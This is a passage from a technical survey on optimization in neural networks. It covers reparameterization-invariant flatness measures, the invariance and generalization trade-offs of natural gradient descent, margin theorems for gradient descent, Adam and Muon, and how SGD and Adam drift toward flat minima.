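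Other definitions of flatness have the same problem. At $(1,1)$, the worst-case rise in loss within a radius of 0.1 is about 0.011. At $(0.1, 10)$ it is at least 0.5, because the point $(0, 10)$ is within that radius and the output there is zero. Another definition uses the volume of the connected low-loss region, which Dinh and colleagues prove is infinite at every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network where neither layer is zero. In the two-weight model, the values of $b$ that keep $ab$ within $s$ of 1 form an interval of length $2s/a$. Between $a=1$ and $a=A$ these intervals cover an area of $2s\ln A$, which grows without limit as $A$ increases. The volume in the definition of the LLC avoids this because it includes only weights near the solution.

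Counting how many eigenvalues are large doesn't solve the problem either. In a deeper network, rescaling can make all the nonzero eigenvalues arbitrarily large, except for at most as many as the size of the smallest layer. Dinh and colleagues didn't find a similar construction for the worst-case rise in loss within a random subspace of the weights.

They also make a broader argument that applies to networks without ReLUs. A developer can describe the same set of functions with different coordinates, which can change the curvature at a solution without changing the function. Suppose a model has one positive weight $w$ and two equally good solutions, $w=1$ and $w=2$, each with curvature 1. If the developer stores $u=w^2$ instead, the curvatures become $1/4$ and $1/16$, so $w=2$ is the flatter solution. If the developer stores $u=1/w$, they become 1 and 16, so $w=1$ is flatter.

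*On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) objects that Dinh and colleagues compare both descriptions against one fixed space, when they should measure flatness relative to each description's own parameter space. This is a fair reply to the argument from coordinates, but it doesn't answer the rescaling argument, because $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ are two points in the same parameter space.

### Gradient descent still depends on the coordinates

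Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima standard training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. They constructed their sharp solutions by rescaling parameters, and training might never reach them.

In the two-weight model, gradient descent often can't settle at a minimum. Close to a minimum, each step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature $h$ by $1-\eta h$, so the displacement grows if $\eta h$ exceeds 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the factor at $(1,1)$ is 0.8, and small errors shrink. At $(10,0.1)$, $\eta h = 0.1 \times 100.01 \approx 10$, and the factor is about $-9$. If we start at $(10, 0.101)$, the error $ab-1$ goes from 0.01 to $-0.09$, 0.81, $-7.3$ and 62, and the run diverges. At this learning rate, gradient descent can settle only at minima where the curvature $a^2+b^2$ is below 20.

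A smaller learning rate can give a different outcome. At 0.03 the limit on $a^2+b^2$ is about 67, so $(10,0.1)$ is still unstable. Starting from $(10,0.101)$, the error grows for a dozen steps and reaches about 29. These large steps shift the balance between $a$ and $b$, and the run then settles at a flatter minimum, with a trace of about 7.9, that computes the same function as $(10,0.1)$.

This preference can also affect which function a network learns. If the correct output is $c$ instead of 1, the flattest way to split $c$ between the two weights has a trace of $2|c|$. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent therefore can't settle at any solution when $|c|$ is above 10. In a model where several functions fit the data, the same kind of limit could exclude some of them.

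The debate about flatness often confuses the question of why a given function generalizes with the question of where SGD goes. A measure that changes under rescaling can't adequately explain why a function generalizes. It may still be the right measure for describing where SGD goes, because SGD's own steps also change under rescaling, but only if we measure flatness in the coordinates the optimizer used.

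### Measures built to be invariant

The simplest repair is to multiply curvature by the size of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, define a measure for each layer $l$, which later work calls relative flatness:

$$\kappa^l = \lVert w_l\rVert^2\, h^l_{\max}$$

Here $h^l_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for that layer's weights alone; a variant uses the trace instead. Rescaling whole layers changes neither version. In the two-weight model, for example, the measure for $a$ is $a^2 \cdot b^2$, which is 1 at every solution. But multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor can change both. For that case, Petzka and colleagues offer a measure built from $w^\top H w$ for each neuron, which stays the same under every rescaling of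 individual weights that leaves the function unchanged.

Petzka's group trained 144 small image classifiers with different starting points, batch sizes and learning rates. The trace version of relative flatness, computed on the last hidden layer, had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap between test and training error. When they rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25, this correlation stayed the same, while the ordinary Hessian measures became nearly useless. This confirms the invariance, but it doesn't show that flatness caused the smaller gap, because batch size and learning rate varied along with flatness. Other results are mixed. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) cites later work by the same group that ranked relative flatness among the best predictors of a small gap. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*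 (2023) found no significant correlation when it tested relative flatness in a study of networks' internal representations.

Liang and colleagues' Fisher–Rao norm (2019) replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix $F$, and its square is $\theta^\top F\,\theta$. If we treat the output $ab$ as the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, then

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

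and the squared norm is $4(ab)^2$, or 4 at every solution. *A Function-Centric Perspective* notes that the norm is invariant only in architectures that satisfy the assumptions of its derivation. It isn't invariant under every change of coordinates, because the weights themselves appear in the formula, and simply storing $w+5$ in place of $w$ would alter it.

Jang and colleagues' information-geometric sharpness (2022) combines curvature with the Fisher matrix. It does not change under reparameterization or the rescaling of ReLU networks, but *A Function-Centric Perspective* left it out because it was infeasible to compute for the networks in that study.

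Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, take a more general approach. Any statement about steepness assumes some way of measuring distance between weight settings, and the matrix that specifies it is the metric, $G$. The usual choice is the identity matrix, which people leave out of their formulas. Kristiadi and colleagues propose writing it down and using $G^{-1}H$ in place of $H$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, then at a minimum both matrices change in the same way:

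$$H \to J^{-\top} H J^{-1}, \qquad G \to J^{-\top} G J^{-1}$$

The factors of $J$ then cancel in the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$. For example, if we store $u=10w$ instead of $w$, a curvature of 1 becomes 0.01, but $G$ also goes from 1 to 0.01, so the ratio is still 1. Any metric works, as long as we transform it along with the weights.

They also show that if we ignore the metric, a standard Bayesian score for a model depends on how its weights are parametrized. When they rewrote a trained network with weight normalization, which stores the length of the weights separately from their direction, the score went from $-212.7$ to $-227.1$, although the part that comes from the loss stayed at $-143.4$.

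However, this method answers only the argument from coordinates. It guarantees that one solution gets the same number in every coordinate system, but not that two different weight settings that compute the same function get the same number. With the identity as metric, the trace of $G^{-1}H$ is still 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,0.1)$. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave such symmetries to future work. Some metrics do handle them. For example, if $G$ is diagonal with entries $1/a^2$ and $1/b^2$, the trace is $2a^2b^2$, which is 2 at every solution.

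If we use the Fisher matrix $F$ as the metric in the two-weight model, the measure is invariant but has the same value at every solution, so we can't use it to distinguish them. $F$ seems like a natural choice because it depends on predictions, but it has no inverse here, since moving along the curve $ab=1$ doesn't change the prediction. We can instead use the pseudoinverse $F^+$, which inverts $F$ in the directions where it is nonzero and ignores the others. Because $F$ equals $H$ at every solution in this model, the trace of $F^+H$ is always 1.

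| Quantity | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | What it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of $H$ | 2 | 100.01 | Rotations of the weights |
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/2 | Any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, and rescaling |
| Relative flatness of $a$ | 1 | 1 | Rescaling of whole layers |
| Squared Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | 4 | Rescaling, in suitable architectures |
| Trace of $G^{-1}H$, with $G$ the identity | 2 | 100.01 | Changes of coordinates that also transform $G$, but not rescaling |
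| Trace of $F^+H$ | 1 | 1 | Both, but it is 1 at every solution |

The LLC stays the same under a smooth change of coordinates because such a change, like a change in curvature, affects only the constant in the volume law. Near $(10,0.1)$ the low-loss strip is about seven times narrower than near $(1,1)$, but both strips shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The inverse of the coordinate change must also be smooth. Substituting $w=v^3$, whose inverse is not smooth at zero, turns the loss $w^2$ into $v^6$ and lowers the LLC from $1/2$ to $1/6$. This invariance makes the LLC attractive for comparing solutions from different optimizers, as Saghir and colleagues did with SGD and NGD.

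Estimates of the LLC aren't invariant in this way, because the term that keeps the sampler near the solution depends on the ordinary distance between weights. With the settings Urdshals and colleagues chose for the Pythia models, the estimate would be about 0.08 at $(1,1)$ and 0.45 at $(10,0.1)$. A difference in estimated LLC between solutions found by two optimizers could therefore come partly from how the weights are scaled.

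### A Fisher-based account of SGD

In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) try to use one invariant measure, $S_R = \mathrm{Tr}(F^{-1}H)$, to explain both which minima SGD reaches and why they generalize. They argue that the noise in SGD's gradients has the same shape as the Fisher matrix, so SGD ends up most often at minima with low $S_R$.

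The theory has serious gaps, starting with its assumption that $F$ has an inverse near every minimum. In a ReLU network, rescaling two layers can leave the predictions unchanged, so $F$ has a zero eigenvalue in that direction and the assumption fails in the case that Dinh and colleagues raised. The formula for how often SGD visits each region solves the equation in the proof only if $F$ is twice the identity matrix, which removes the geometry from the argument. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the probability they derive for each minimum depends only on $H$, and that they inserted $F$ by multiplying and dividing by the same factor. Their bound on the generalization gap shrinks as $S_R$ rises, but they conclude the opposite.

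Their experiments are more useful. They trained small networks on two image datasets and estimated $S_R$ from the diagonal of $F$, so the estimate is only approximately invariant. On handwritten digits, raising SGD's batch size from 32 to 512 increased $S_R$ from 388 to 71,656, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. But the ordinary Hessian trace rose almost in proportion, from 0.8 to 143.7, so $S_R$ added little information there. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the learning rate that gave the lowest $S_R$ also gave the worst accuracy, 60.9%, because training had become unstable.

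The choice of measure mattered more in the comparison of optimizers. On CIFAR-10, Adam's solution was sharper than SGD's by the Hessian trace (1,158 against 826) but flatter by $S_R$ (about 227,000 against 386,000). Kristiadi and colleagues used another metric, the average of squared gradients that Adam divides by, and found Adam's minima much sharper than SGD's. A claim that one optimizer finds flatter solutions than another is therefore incomplete without the metric used.

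### When natural gradient descent ignores the parameters

Another way to remove the dependence on coordinates is to change the optimizer. Suppose we describe a model with weights $\theta$ or with other weights $w$, where $\theta = \mathcal{P}(w)$, and let $J$ now be the matrix of derivatives of $\theta$ with respect to $w$. The chain rule gives $\nabla_w L = J^\top \nabla_\theta L$ and $F_w = J^\top F_\theta J$. If $J$ is square and invertible, a natural gradient step in $w$ moves $\theta$ in the direction

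$$-J\,(J^\top F_\theta J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla_\theta L = -F_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$$

This is the natural gradient step in $\theta$. *Depth Without the Magic* (Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár, 2021) states the general theorem that natural gradient descent follows the same path through function space whichever parameterization we use, if the steps are infinitesimally small and both $J$ and $F_\theta$ have full rank throughout training.

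In the two-weight model, ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps moves the product $ab$ toward 1 at a rate of $(a^2+b^2)$ times the remaining error, which is about fifty times faster near $(10,0.1)$ than near $(1,1)$. Under natural gradient descent, the rate equals the remaining error, as if the model had a single weight equal to $ab$.

Kristiadi and colleagues point out that gradient descent, like the natural gradient, would follow the same path in any coordinates if we transformed the metric it implicitly uses whenever we changed coordinates. Standard software doesn't do this, whereas the Fisher matrix used by the natural gradient transforms correctly without extra work.

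Each condition of the theorem fails in practice. Real steps have a finite size, and Song, Song and Ermon show in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) that such steps are invariant only to first order. They add that practitioners often set the learning rate near 1, far from infinitesimal. For example, networks with parameters $(1, 0.5)$ and $(10, 0.05)$ both output 0.5. One natural gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes the first network's output to 1.08 and the second's to 1.00. With a learning rate of 0.1, both reach about 0.55.

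The Fisher matrix of a large network also lacks full rank, because many directions in weight space leave the predictions unchanged. It therefore has no inverse, but researchers can use the pseudoinverse instead. Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) prove in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* that the resulting change in the function is the same in any two descriptions linked by a smooth, invertible change of weights. The change in the weights may differ, which they consider less important. The result doesn't extend to descriptions without such a link. At $a=b=0$, for example, the gradient of the two-weight model is zero, so no gradient method can move it, but a model with a single weight starting at $w=0$ moves toward 1 immediately.

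Most implementations add a small constant to the diagonal of $F$ before inverting it, instead of using the pseudoinverse. This is called damping. It keeps the calculation stable but makes the update depend partly on ordinary distance between weights again. With a damping constant of 1, the rate in the two-weight model falls to 0.67 of the error at $(1,1)$ and 0.99 at $(10,0.1)$. Approximations of $F$ that take less compute also lose some of the invariance. K-FAC, which approximates $F$ by products of smaller matrices, is invariant only under a limited class of parameter changes.

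### What natural gradient descent can lose

If natural gradient descent ignores how a model is parameterized, it also ignores any useful preference that the parameterization would otherwise give to training. Kerekes and colleagues tested this on linear models, where the preferences of gradient descent are well understood. (The wider question is how far the parameter-function map itself favours simple functions, whatever the optimizer.)

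Their main case is a linear classifier that predicts a label $y$, either $1$ or $-1$, from the sign of $\beta\cdot x$. The two classes can be separated perfectly, and many choices of the weights $\beta$ make no training errors. Earlier researchers had proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which is the smallest $\beta$ with $y\,\beta\cdot x \geq 1$ on every example. The measure of size depends on the parameterization. If we train $\beta$ directly, it is the ordinary length. If we write each entry of $\beta$ as a product of $L$ weights, it is a norm with exponent $2/L$. For $L=2$ this is the sum of absolute values, which favours solutions where most entries are zero.

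Natural gradient descent with tiny steps has no such preference. Kerekes and colleagues prove that its predictions on the training examples stay the same if we apply any invertible linear transformation to the inputs. For instance, doubling one input feature just halves its weight. No fixed norm of $\beta$ has this property, so natural gradient descent can't be minimizing one.

They also work out what it does instead when a model has at least as many weights as training examples. Let $s$ be the model's score for one training example, which is $\beta\cdot x$ in the linear case. Up to a constant factor, the natural gradient changes it at the rate

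$$\frac{ds}{dt} = y\left(1+e^{-ys}\right)$$

No other training example appears in this equation. The rate approaches $y$ as training continues, so all the scores grow equally fast and every example ends up with nearly the same margin. The resulting classifier depends on all the examples, as in least-squares regression, whereas a maximum-margin classifier usually depends on a few near the boundary. The result extends to nonlinear networks if the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights has full rank.

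Kerekes and colleagues tested generalization on inputs with 1,000 random features, only the first 20 of which affected the label. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, gradient descent reached up to 90% test accuracy when each entry of $\beta$ was a product of two or three weights. Natural gradient descent performed at chance level. With more than 1,000 examples, natural gradient descent still did worse than gradient descent. It improved when they averaged the Fisher matrix over a much larger set of inputs than the training examples, but it never matched gradient descent.

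The theorem fixes the scores only on training examples, so it doesn't imply the chance-level result. Kerekes and colleagues show that, with the pseudoinverse, $\beta$ should approach the direction of the least-squares solution. By a rough calculation, that solution would have a test accuracy of about 66% with 500 training examples. Part of the failure may therefore come from the implementation or the starting weights. The gap between 66% and 90% would still be large, and we would expect it from losing the preference for sparse solutions.

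Kerekes and colleagues found that natural gradient descent fails even more clearly on matrix completion, which here means filling in the missing entries of a rank-5 matrix. If the model is a product of two matrices, a gradient step that corrects one known entry changes a row of one factor and a column of the other, and so changes other entries of the product. Gradient descent can find low-rank solutions this way. Natural gradient descent changes only the known entries and leaves the missing ones at their starting values. The researchers searched widely over training settings and found none that helped.

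These models are linear, and the tasks suit gradient descent with the right parameterization. Kerekes and colleagues don't conclude that natural gradient descent generalizes badly as a rule.

### When rescaling the gradient helps

A year earlier, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, had identified conditions that favour each method. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix $P$ before taking a step, and NGD uses $P=F^{-1}$. They studied linear regression with more features than training examples, so that many weight settings fit the data perfectly. Starting from zero, training ends at

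$$\theta_P = P X^\top (X P X^\top)^{-1} y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ is the list of targets. Among all perfect fits, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weights. NGD finds the one whose squared output is smallest on average over the whole population of inputs.

Gradient descent and NGD can reach quite different solutions. In the earlier example, with a single training input $(2,1)$ and target 5, gradient descent stops at $w=(2,1)$. If the two features are uncorrelated with mean zero and have variances 4 and 1, respectively, NGD stops at $w=(1.25, 2.5)$. On the new input $(0,1)$, the gradient descent solution predicts 1 and the NGD solution predicts 2.5.

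Whether gradient descent or natural gradient descent (NGD) finds the better fit depends on the task. Amari and colleagues split the test error into a part caused by noise in the labels and a part that remains without noise. They prove that NGD minimizes the noise part among a broad class of preconditioners. If the model is misspecified, meaning it can't represent the true function exactly, the part it misses acts like extra noise. The noise-free part of the error is lower for gradient descent when the true weights are all of similar size, and lower for NGD when the true function depends mostly on the features that vary least.

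The same patterns appeared in small neural networks trained to imitate other networks on image data. As label noise increased, gradient descent got worse faster than natural gradient descent (NGD). NGD also overtook gradient descent when the small networks imitated a larger one that had trained long enough to be hard to copy. Preconditioners between the two methods sometimes beat both.

NGD's advantage depends on computing $F$ from the whole population of inputs. Amari and colleagues approximated that population with up to 100,000 unlabeled images. In linear regression, if $F$ comes only from the training examples, NGD ends at the same solution as gradient descent, whether $F$ is inverted with damping or with the pseudoinverse. In their network experiments, NGD also behaved more like gradient descent as they reduced the number of unlabeled images. An optimizer that estimates $F$ from its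 training data may therefore speed up training without gaining this resistance to noise.

The two papers are compatible because they change different things. Amari and colleagues hold the parameterization fixed and ask how much each input feature should count. In Kerekes and colleagues' sparse task, the features are independent and equally variable, so the regression theory would predict no difference between NGD and gradient descent on $\beta$ itself. The best results on that task came from writing $\beta$ as a product of weights, which biases gradient descent toward sparse solutions. NGD removes that bias, which hurts when the true function is sparse and could help when it isn't.

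## What theory proves about the solutions each optimizer prefers

Linear regression is simple enough that Amari and colleagues could derive exactly which solutions gradient descent and natural gradient descent (NGD) reach. For SGD, Adam and Muon, there are two main kinds of theorem. Margin theorems describe the direction in which a classifier's weights grow once it can fit every label, and drift theorems describe how noise moves a network among solutions that already fit the data equally well. Both kinds assume idealized optimizers, and small departures from those assumptions can change the conclusions.

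### One training point, two classifiers

A linear classifier labels an input $x$ by the sign of its score, $w\cdot x$. The logistic loss on an example with label $y$ is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. If some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable, and making that $w$ longer always lowers the loss. The loss then approaches zero but never reaches it as the weights grow without limit. The theorems describe the direction of $w$ because the predicted labels depend only on that direction.

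Suppose the only training point is $(2,1)$, with label $+1$, and training starts at $w=(0,0)$. The gradient always lies along $(2,1)$, so gradient descent moves $w$ in that direction. Sign descent, our stand-in for Adam, moves $w$ along $(1,1)$. Both drive the training loss to zero. But on the new point $(1,-1.5)$, $w=(2,1)$ gives a score of $0.5$ and $w=(1,1)$ gives $-0.5$, so the two classifiers assign opposite labels.

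The margin of a classifier is its lowest score $y\,w\cdot x$ on any training example, divided by the size of $w$. We can measure size by the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary length, or by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute entry. Each optimizer wins by a different measure:

| Rule | Direction of $w$ | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin | Label for $(1,-1.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
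| Gradient descent | $(2,1)$ | 2.24 | 2.5 | $+1$ |
| Sign descent | $(1,1)$ | 2.12 | 3 | $-1$ |

The maximum-margin classifier is the smallest $w$ whose scores are all at least 1. It is $(0.4, 0.2)$ when we measure size with the $\ell_2$ norm and $(1/3, 1/3)$ when we use the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

With more training points the direction changes during training, but the link between the rule and the norm remains. For sign descent starting at zero, the argument goes roughly as follows:

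1. Let $S$ be the sum of the learning rates so far. No weight has moved further than $S$, so the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $w$ is at most $S$.
2. Let $\gamma$ be the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin that any classifier achieves on these data. Once the loss is small, the absolute entries of the gradient add up to at least about $\gamma$ times the loss. Each step therefore cuts the loss by a fraction of at least about $\eta\gamma$, and the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma S}$, up to lower-order terms.
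3. A loss that small requires every score to be at least about $\gamma S$.
4. Dividing by the norm gives a margin of at least about $\gamma$, which is also the maximum.

The learning rate has to shrink over time for the neglected terms to stay small.

### The margin theorems and their conditions

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the result for gradient descent. From any starting point,

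$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the smallest vector in $\ell_2$ norm with all scores at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each weighted by roughly $e^{-\text{score}}$. As the scores grow, the examples with the lowest scores dominate this sum, and they end up determining the direction of $w$.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam maximizes the $\ell_\infty$ margin instead, if we leave out the constant $\epsilon$ in its denominator. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended this to any number of classes, where the weights form a matrix. They also showed that spectral descent, which is Muon without momentum and with an exact decomposition, maximizes the margin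 measured by the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

| Optimizer | Where it tends | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Largest $\ell_2$ margin | Separable data, a loss with an exponential tail, a small constant learning rate |
| Adam | Largest $\ell_\infty$ margin | Separable data, full batches, $\epsilon=0$, $\beta_1\le\beta_2$, no zero entries in the first gradient, learning rates that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum |
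| Spectral descent | Largest spectral-norm margin | Separable data, exact decomposition, learning rates that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum |
| AdamW | A stationary point of the loss under an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the weights | $\epsilon=0$, and the run converges |

Xie and Li (2024) proved the result for AdamW. Here, a stationary point is one that satisfies the KKT conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. Weight decay creates the limit on the weights' size. Without averaging, each AdamW step moves a weight by at most $\eta$ and shrinks it by $\eta\lambda$ times its size, and these two effects balance when the weight's size reaches $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the run on $(2,1)$ stops near $w=(10,10)$, which has the same direction as under sign descent but is finite.

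To include Muon, let the input be the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and let the score be the sum of the entrywise products with the weight matrix. Gradient descent tends toward $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, while exact Muon and sign descent both tend toward the identity. As with the single steps compared earlier, a rotation by 45 degrees separates them:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

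When the training example is $A$ with label $+1$, the weights tend toward $A$ itself under gradient descent, the identity under Muon and a matrix of ones under sign descent. These weights give the new input $X$ scores of 1, 2 and $-2$ respectively, so this time sign descent predicts a different label from the other two.

### Small constants change the limit

In practice Adam has a positive $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$. Once the gradient is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the denominator is almost constant and Adam takes ordinary gradient steps. Wang and colleagues (2022) had already proved that Adam with any fixed positive $\epsilon$ ends up maximizing the $\ell_2$ margin, like gradient descent. Taken literally, this contradicts the other result for Adam in every real run.

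*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciles them by working out how long each phase lasts. When the learning rate is proportional to $(t+1)^{-a}$, with $a$ between $1/3$ and 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to $(\log(1/\epsilon))^{1/(1-a)}$. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin. The number of steps needed to get substantially closer to the largest $\ell_2$ margin grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, because the weights are already large when the updates become gradient-like, and gradient steps on a tiny loss change their direction very slowly.

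The $(2,1)$ example shows how slow this is. Adam without averaging, at a constant learning rate of 0.001, moves along $(1,1)$ for about 6,100 steps, reaching $w\approx(6.1, 6.1)$ as the loss falls to about $10^{-8}$. Its direction then bends toward $(2,1)$, but the predicted label of $(1,-1.5)$ flips only after roughly $7\times10^{15}$ steps, when $w$ reaches about $(18.6, 12.4)$. So the theorem with $\epsilon=0$ better describes any practical run, even though it is wrong about the limit.

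Fan and Szepesvári also tested this on eight synthetic datasets of 64 points each. At $\epsilon=10^{-11}$, they measured the classifier when Adam's updates were already nearly proportional to the gradient. Its $\ell_2$ margin still fell short of the $\ell_2$ optimum by 83% of the gap between that optimum and the best $\ell_\infty$-optimal classifier.

Muon has a similar problem. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that Muon with a fixed number of Newton–Schulz passes and a positive $\epsilon$ ends at the same classifier as gradient descent. Five passes of the original polynomial multiply very small singular values by $3.4445^5 \approx 485$. When the gradient $G$ is tiny compared with $\epsilon$, the update is therefore close to $485\,G/\epsilon$, an ordinary gradient step. But the proof for the logistic loss requires a learning rate far below anything developers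 use. With Muon's default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-7}$, the upper limit for the $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ example is about $1.6\times10^{-10}$.

Even before the gradient becomes that small, five passes don't produce the exact Muon step. On $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, they weight the two directions by about 0.69 and 1.11, so the weaker direction gets the larger step. Wu and colleagues prove that, with $\epsilon=0$, a fixed number of passes can lead to a classifier that maximizes neither margin. They recover the spectral-norm result by letting the number of passes grow slowly during training.

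Batch size can also change which solution Adam reaches. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam with one example per step reaches the largest $\ell_2$ margin, even with $\epsilon=0$. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, reaches the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin at every batch size. Arguments about sign descent therefore don't necessarily apply to Adam with small batches.

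### Networks with several layers

The extension to deeper models covers homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) proved that steepest-descent methods on these networks, including gradient descent and sign descent, approach stationary points of a margin problem that uses the method's norm. Gronich and Vardi (2026) give related results for Adam and Muon in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

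These results are much weaker than those for linear classifiers. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of which features two-layer networks learn, notes that the margin problem may have several stationary points. For example, write the linear classifier as a network with output $a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2$ and train it on $(2,1)$ by gradient descent. The smallest weights that give this point a score of 1 are $a_1=b_1=1/\sqrt2$ and $a_2=b_2=0$, which is the classifier $w=(0.5, 0)$. But $a_1=b_1=0$ and $a_2=b_2=1$ is also a stationary point, with $w=(0,1)$, and gradient descent heads toward it if $a_1$ and $b_1$ start at zero. The two classifiers assign opposite labels to $(1,-1.5)$, so the theorem does not determine that label even when the optimizer is fixed.

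### How noise moves SGD along a valley

The margin theorems cover training in which the weights grow forever. Drift theorems apply when the loss has minima at finite weights and those minima form a connected set, like the curve $ab=1$. Plain gradient descent stops when it reaches that set, but SGD keeps moving because its gradients are noisy.

The easiest case to analyze is label noise, where training adds a fresh random number $\xi$ to the target at every step. Return to the network with output $ab$ and target 1. On the curve $ab=1$, the noisy gradient is $-\xi\,(b,a)$, so one step gives

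$$a \to a + \eta\xi b, \qquad b \to b + \eta\xi a$$

Since $\xi$ is positive as often as negative, we might expect the steps to cancel. To first order they do. But the same step changes the imbalance between the weights by

$$a^2-b^2 \;\to\; (1-\eta^2\xi^2)\,(a^2-b^2)$$

which is a reduction whatever the sign of $\xi$. The later steps that pull $ab$ back toward 1 also shrink the imbalance. Over time the weights drift from $(10, 0.1)$ to near $(1,1)$, and the trace of the Hessian falls from 100.01 to about 2. If $\xi$ is $0.5$ or $-0.5$ and the learning rate is 0.001, the imbalance halves about every 2.8 million steps. A learning rate of 0.01 makes this about a hundred times faster.

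The general mechanism works like this:

1. SGD reaches the set of minima. This takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor.
2. Noise pushes the weights up the sides of the valley, and the gradient pulls them back. In a direction with curvature $h$, the variance of the displacement settles at about $\eta/(2h)$ times the variance of the gradient noise.
3. Under label noise, the noise variance is itself proportional to the curvature, say $\alpha h$. The displacement therefore has the same variance, about $\eta\alpha/2$, in every curved direction.
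4. This jitter raises the average loss by half the curvature times the variance, summed over directions, which comes to $\frac{\eta\alpha}{4}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$.
5. The average loss is lower where the trace is smaller, so the steps have a slight bias toward flatter parts of the valley. The bias per step is proportional to $\eta^2$, and a substantial move takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps.

Blanc and colleagues (2020) proved a local version of this for squared loss. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) extended it to constant learning rates and a wider class of losses. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) tracked SGD over the full $1/\eta^2$ steps and allowed other kinds of noise, for which the jitter differs between directions and SGD reduces a weighted sum of curvatures instead of the trace. Momentum doesn't change the result.

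In the two-weight model, the drift does not change the function. The drift affects behavior when different functions fit the training data and have different traces.

### The sharpness that Adam reduces

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extended the analysis to Adam. Under label noise and with $\epsilon=0$, they proved that if Adam's drift comes to rest, it does so at a stationary point of

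$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\mathrm{Diag}(H)^{1/2}\right) = \sum_i \sqrt{H_{ii}}$$

The square root comes from Adam's denominator. Near a minimum, the average squared gradient of weight $i$ comes almost entirely from noise, so it is proportional to $H_{ii}$, and Adam divides by its square root. The push to reduce each $H_{ii}$ is therefore multiplied by $1/\sqrt{H_{ii}}$, and $\nabla H_{ii}/\sqrt{H_{ii}}$ is twice the gradient of $\sqrt{H_{ii}}$.

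Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two weights $x$ and $y$ whose minima form a tilted ellipse:

$$L(x,y) = \frac12\left(\frac{(x+y)^2}{2a^2} + \frac{(y-x)^2}{2b^2} - 1 - \xi\right)^2$$

With $a=2$ and $b=1$, we can compute where each measure is lowest. By symmetry there are others, but one minimum for each is:

| Point on the ellipse | $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ | $\sum_i\sqrt{H_{ii}}$ |
|---|---|---|
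| $(1.41, 1.41)$, lowest trace | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| $(0.95, 1.58)$, lowest Adam measure | 1.6 | 1.26 |

In the simulation, SGD went to the tip of the ellipse and Adam to a point nearer an axis. Unlike the trace, Adam's measure changes if we rotate the coordinates, because it uses only the diagonal of $H$.

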